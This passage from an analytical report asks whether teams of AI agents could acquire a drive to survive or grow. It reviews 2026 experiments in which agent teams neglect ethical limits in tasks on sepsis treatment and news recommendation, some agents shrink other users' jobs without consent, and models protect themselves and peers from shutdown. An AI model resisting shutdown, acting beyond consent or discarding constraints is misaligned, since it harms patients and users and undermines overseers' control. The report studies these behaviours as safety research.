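Copying and coordination could make a pool look more like a single agent, but people disagree about whether even human organizations are agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some are. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Economists explain a firm's behavior by treating it as one agent that seeks profit. If they can't explain it as well any other way, List thinks that is a provisional reason to believe the firm really is an agent. A strike is not an agent in this account, because the individual workers are the ones acting.

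A more skeptical essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that bureaucracies and markets have nothing we could reasonably call intentions, although people have long described them as if they did.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members supports, a problem that List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have studied. Suppose an automated office should stay open only if its work is still needed, no other office could do it, and its costs are reasonable. Three reviewing services vote on each condition.

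| | Still needed? | No other office could do it? | Reasonable costs? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | No | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Service B | Yes | No | Yes | Close |
| Service C | Yes | Yes | No | Close |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stay open |

All three services conclude that the office should close, but when they vote on each condition for staying open separately, a majority finds it met. The office therefore stays open, although none of the services has a stake in it or wants to keep it.

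This is not yet a drive, because the result depends on how the designers phrased the rule. If they had written it so that the office closed only when three conditions for closure were met, the same pattern of disagreement could close an office that every reviewer wanted to keep. The designers can avoid both mistakes by having the services vote directly on whether to close the office.

List's test suggests a way to tell when a pool has a drive. If we can predict how the pool will respond to an unfamiliar threat from its services' tasks alone, we don't need to suppose that it is trying to survive. The office whose monitoring service restarts its programs is an example. If the pool kept finding new ways to stay open that no service's task explained, it would be reasonable to treat survival as one of its goals.

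### Corporations, governments and human restraint

If corporations are agents, their record is evidence of what powerful non-human agents do. Grace takes the usual argument that superhuman AI would be catastrophic and replaces "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations have goals that differ from most people's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual, so the argument implies that they will take control of the future. But the problems they cause are ones people can mostly keep under control, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

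Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are made of humans who can restrain them, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be catastrophic. But anyone who replies this way has to add these conditions to the argument about AI and show that AI systems are different.

Governments may be a better comparison because the largest are more powerful than any corporation, and they limit what corporations can do. Their record is worse than that of corporations, since they have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized great power and caused disasters for many people. Still, no government has ever ruled everyone. We can also infer little from this record about organizations without self-interest, because the people running those governments often had their own power to protect.

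Human restraint is the most important of these replies for a pool of AI services, because the services would replace the humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people help run them. If AI does more of the work, this "implicit alignment" could weaken without any AI system seeking power, just from people and institutions following their own local incentives.

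*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters for predictions about society as a whole, but an office that replaced its staff with software would lose the staff's restraint even if AI never improved again.

In several of the earlier cases, human members held their organizations back. Some polio volunteers left when the foundation changed its work, and managers who were safe from takeover avoided the trouble of opening new plants. Staff can also refuse an order or tell a reporter about it. Replacing them with software removes these restraints, but it also removes the careers that gave staff a reason to defend the organization. The office should then defend itself less if the careers had mattered more, but it could defend itself harder if the restraints had, provided that some service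 had an open-ended task. The human cases can't show which would happen, because none of them removed the careers and left the restraints in place.

Keeping a few people in the system might not preserve the restraint that people provide. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network in which AI agents set the objectives and hire human experts only for narrow tasks. Those experts would still have an income to protect, but they might know too little about the whole plan to object to it. To restrain the system, they would need to see all of the plan and have the authority to stop it. They would also need a guarantee of equally good work elsewhere, so that they would not lose income by closing the system.

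## Experiments on teams of AI agents

Like a human expert, an AI agent that sees only part of a plan may fail to object to it, even though the agent has no income to protect. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of several AI agents, which had different roles and a common goal, with the same model working alone. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Because AI agents have no salaries or careers, experiments like this exclude those influences more completely than any human case can. But most of them test whether a team respects limits on its work, and few provide evidence about whether it would try to survive.

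### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the twelve tasks were for a consultancy. Shen and colleagues based each one on conduct that had led a US federal agency to act against a company. One task, in which a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits, was based on the lender Countrywide, which had done so by discriminating against some borrowers. Agents with roles such as cost analyst or web search intern emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of roles and simulated the discussion.

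The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents. One task was to write a program that recommended 50 news articles likely to attract many views, although false articles tended to attract more. The other was to write a program that selected intensive care patients for treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. In both tasks, improving the business result made the ethical result worse.

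The main results are for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A second model graded the ethics of the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7, using principles from Anthropic's constitution, a published description of how Claude should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded.

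An AI grader might prefer cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it may have exaggerated the gap, but the human ratings show one too.

### How teams lose constraints

Transcripts suggest that dividing the work was part of the cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Constraints that the manager left out of a subtask tended to disappear. This differs from Merton's account, in which officials kept following a rule after forgetting its purpose. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational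 headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

Agents that objected often had little effect. When some refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and passed their contributions to agents still taking part, so the communications director heard mostly from the willing agents. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that favored misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

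This weakens the hope that AI agents replacing human staff could restrain an organization by refusing, as people sometimes do. Models can refuse, but a refusal restrains a team only if the other members can't work around it.

The single agent's lead in ethics varied a great deal between models. It nearly disappeared in two of the three settings with Opus 4.5, a later model. The table gives the lead on a scale from 0 to 1.

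| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4, had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format. Neither result is reassuring, but together with the Opus 4.5 results they show that dividing work among agents doesn't always make the outcome less ethical.

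### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each leaves the problem to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in AI teams, using five Claude models and new versions of the same tasks.

In their sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. If it treats t of 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

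500 + 35t

so it can treat at most 14 patients within the limit. But 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them means treating at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. The agents had to decide which target to miss.

A team of one project manager and eight coders usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or from a team's results on a different task.

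Srinivasan and colleagues used an AI model to check the transcripts for three behaviors: testing the whole program on real data, noticing harm to patients, and trying to fix it. Mythos Preview did all three less often in teams. Across the five models, controlling for these behaviors reduced the single agents' average lead in the sepsis task from about 24 points to 4. This is good support for diffusion of responsibility, though the researchers observed the behaviors and did not assign them at random. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

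Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. The lead made testing and repairs more common, and the document seems to have made the coders more cautious. In the sepsis task, the combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. It worked less well for Opus 4.6 in the news task, where teams remained 8 points behind a single agent.

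The safety lead has a much broader job than the other coders, but a broad task can still be short, so the breadth need not undo the benefit of bounded tasks. The assigned-goal explanation would apply only to a lead with a standing job, such as keeping a hospital's software safe.

Narrow roles can also protect a constraint if one role is devoted to enforcing it. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against its sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The checking agent classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. When the system received a task that it could complete only by making things up, it first tried to do so, but over five rounds it shifted to refusing and suggesting alternatives. The study had no comparison group, so a single agent might have done as well.

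These results are evidence about neglected constraints but provide little evidence about self-preservation. The tasks concerned clients, readers and patients, and did not involve the teams' own future. For example, a sepsis program that misses patients saves the hospital money, but it doesn't increase the budget of the team that wrote it or keep that team running longer. A team that is careless about patients could still accept being shut down.

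### Competing for a shared budget

Competition for resources is a little closer to a drive for self-preservation or budget growth. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined 77 scenarios in which each agent served its own user but shared a resource with the other agents. The scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. In all four, separate agents generally produced worse results for the group than one agent serving everyone.

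In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the small units of text that a language model produces), but the budget was 100 million. Across 25 such scenarios, a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the greatest possible value, compared with 30 percent for separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another.

Some agents took resources from others by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. The OpenAI models and Qwen did this on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human ones. The agents had no salary or status to gain, but they did have their users' jobs to finish, and that assigned goal is enough to explain their behavior. They were also dividing a fixed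 budget rather than trying to enlarge the whole system's resources.

Inactivity was at least as big a problem. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent of agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. Adding an agent instructed to direct the others toward the most valuable work improved results at every team size. With four or eight users, teams with this extra agent even did better than the single agent.

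Agents can also leave resources unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents failed to use all the capacity available to them after sharing a record of past success. This happened with five different models. The shortfall was smaller when each agent in a group received a different number in its input, perhaps because identical information had been leading copies of one model to make the same choice.

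### Protective tendencies in the members

Most evidence of self-preservation comes from experiments on individual models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight leading models protected other models from shutdown without being told to, and protected themselves more when another model was present.

The tendency to protect other models seems to come from the individual models rather than from the organization. Giving such a model a narrow job may bring the tendency into the team, and the team as a whole might then resist being shut down even though no member's task requires it. Working together could still matter, since the models protected themselves more when other models were present.

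The assigned-goal explanation fits this result poorly, because the models' protective behavior went against their tasks. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of the models' goals (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Kahn also describes a Google DeepMind study in which models' attempts to avoid their own shutdown almost disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the goal. Models may therefore protect themselves to achieve a goal in some experiments and for another reason in others.

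Song said the cause of the new behavior was unknown. The researchers' possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a genuine preference for preservation. The first three are versions of the imitation explanation, and the fourth could be too, depending on where the preference came from.

If imitation is the cause, limiting a service's task gives less protection than Drexler hoped, because a model that has learned to protect itself or others may do so whatever task it is given. Developers would then have to change the training as well as limit the task.

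### Simulations with survival in the rules

In some simulations, agents openly seek resources and survival. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a town of 25 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents worked in factories and shared the output. Each started with enough cash for roughly a week and had to spend about one unit a day. The simulation removed any agent that couldn't pay. Agents could give cash away or attack another resident, and a successful attacker took all the victim's cash.

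Zhang and colleagues changed the prompts to promote or reject each of ten human values. When the prompts rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Betrayal and deception were more common when the prompts promoted power. The researchers also list self-preservation among the behaviors that emerged.

However, every agent was told in its prompt that it must spend cash each day "to survive" and that more cash would help it defeat others. The agents were also ordered to stay in character, and the version of the prompt that promoted power linked strength with survival. Attacking a neighbor for cash made sense under these instructions. Because the rules were the same in every condition, the study does show that the values in a prompt can change how agents compete, but not that the agents would have cared about survival without being told to. Each agent was also trying to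 secure its own survival, whereas the drive considered in this report would belong to the whole system. A useful follow-up would remove the daily cost and every mention of survival, and test whether the agents still hoarded cash.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026), agents played public institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament under three systems of government. For some models, the system made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI judge found at least one breach of the rules in 10 to 80 percent of runs, depending on the system, and the share of runs with severe corruption ranged from zero to 40 percent. But the study measured corruption and abuse of authority, which an institution can commit without trying to survive or grow.

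*Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes agents arguing over a budget. An agricultural agency and an environmental agency, each supported by a lobbyist, tried to influence a higher authority. In one run, a human user playing a researcher recommended giving the agricultural agency 70 percent of the money. The environmental lobbyist objected that at least half should go to conservation, and the authority gave the agricultural agency 45 percent. The agents had no careers, but they argued much as human lobbyists do because their assigned roles required it. The result is therefore not evidence that a team of agents would start lobbying by itself.

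*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes its authors' own system of AI research labs, whose rules also invite requests for money. A human announces a budget for a line of research, the agents that lead the labs decide whether to apply, and AI judges rank the proposals. One small call drew almost a hundred proposals. Writing one takes an agent very little effort, so a large number of proposals doesn't necessarily mean that the agents strongly want resources. An agent can also decline to apply and argue that the work isn't worth doing, which few human agencies would do when their own funding was at stake.

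Asaria and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security evaluations developed coordinators and a division of labor without oversight. This is stronger evidence that a group of agents can organize itself than anything Hammond and colleagues knew of in early 2025. But the agents were pursuing the goals of their evaluations, so the incident isn't evidence that the group wanted to preserve itself.

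### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment in which an AI team asked for a larger budget or argued against its own closure while a single agent faced the same choice. A test comparing the two would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a team and a single agent process the same benefit claims, then let them come across a notice that the office will close on Friday. No one would ask for their opinion, and their instructions wouldn't mention survival. The researchers would record how often any agent objected or tried to prevent the closure.

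They would need to allow for the number of agents. Suppose a single agent objects in 20 percent of runs. If nine agents decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

A team of nine that objected in 87 percent of runs would therefore be no more protective than its members are separately. A higher rate would suggest that working together made the agents more protective, while a lower one would suggest diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion seems quite possible, since coders who ignore missed sepsis cases outside their own subtask might also ignore a closure notice.

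Changing one condition at a time would help to find the cause of any objections.

| Change to the experiment | What it would suggest if most objections stopped |
|---|---|
| All the claims are finished | The agents objected for the sake of their task |
| An equally good office will take over | The agents objected for the sake of their task |
| No agent has the job of planning the budget | The objections depended on that role |
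| A model with different training does the same jobs | The agents had learned to object in training |

If the agents still objected when the work was finished and a good successor was ready, the assigned-goal explanation would become less likely and imitation more likely. The researchers should also score how well each team handles the claims. Otherwise they might mistake a careless team for one that is trying to stay open, or trust a careful team that would resist closure.
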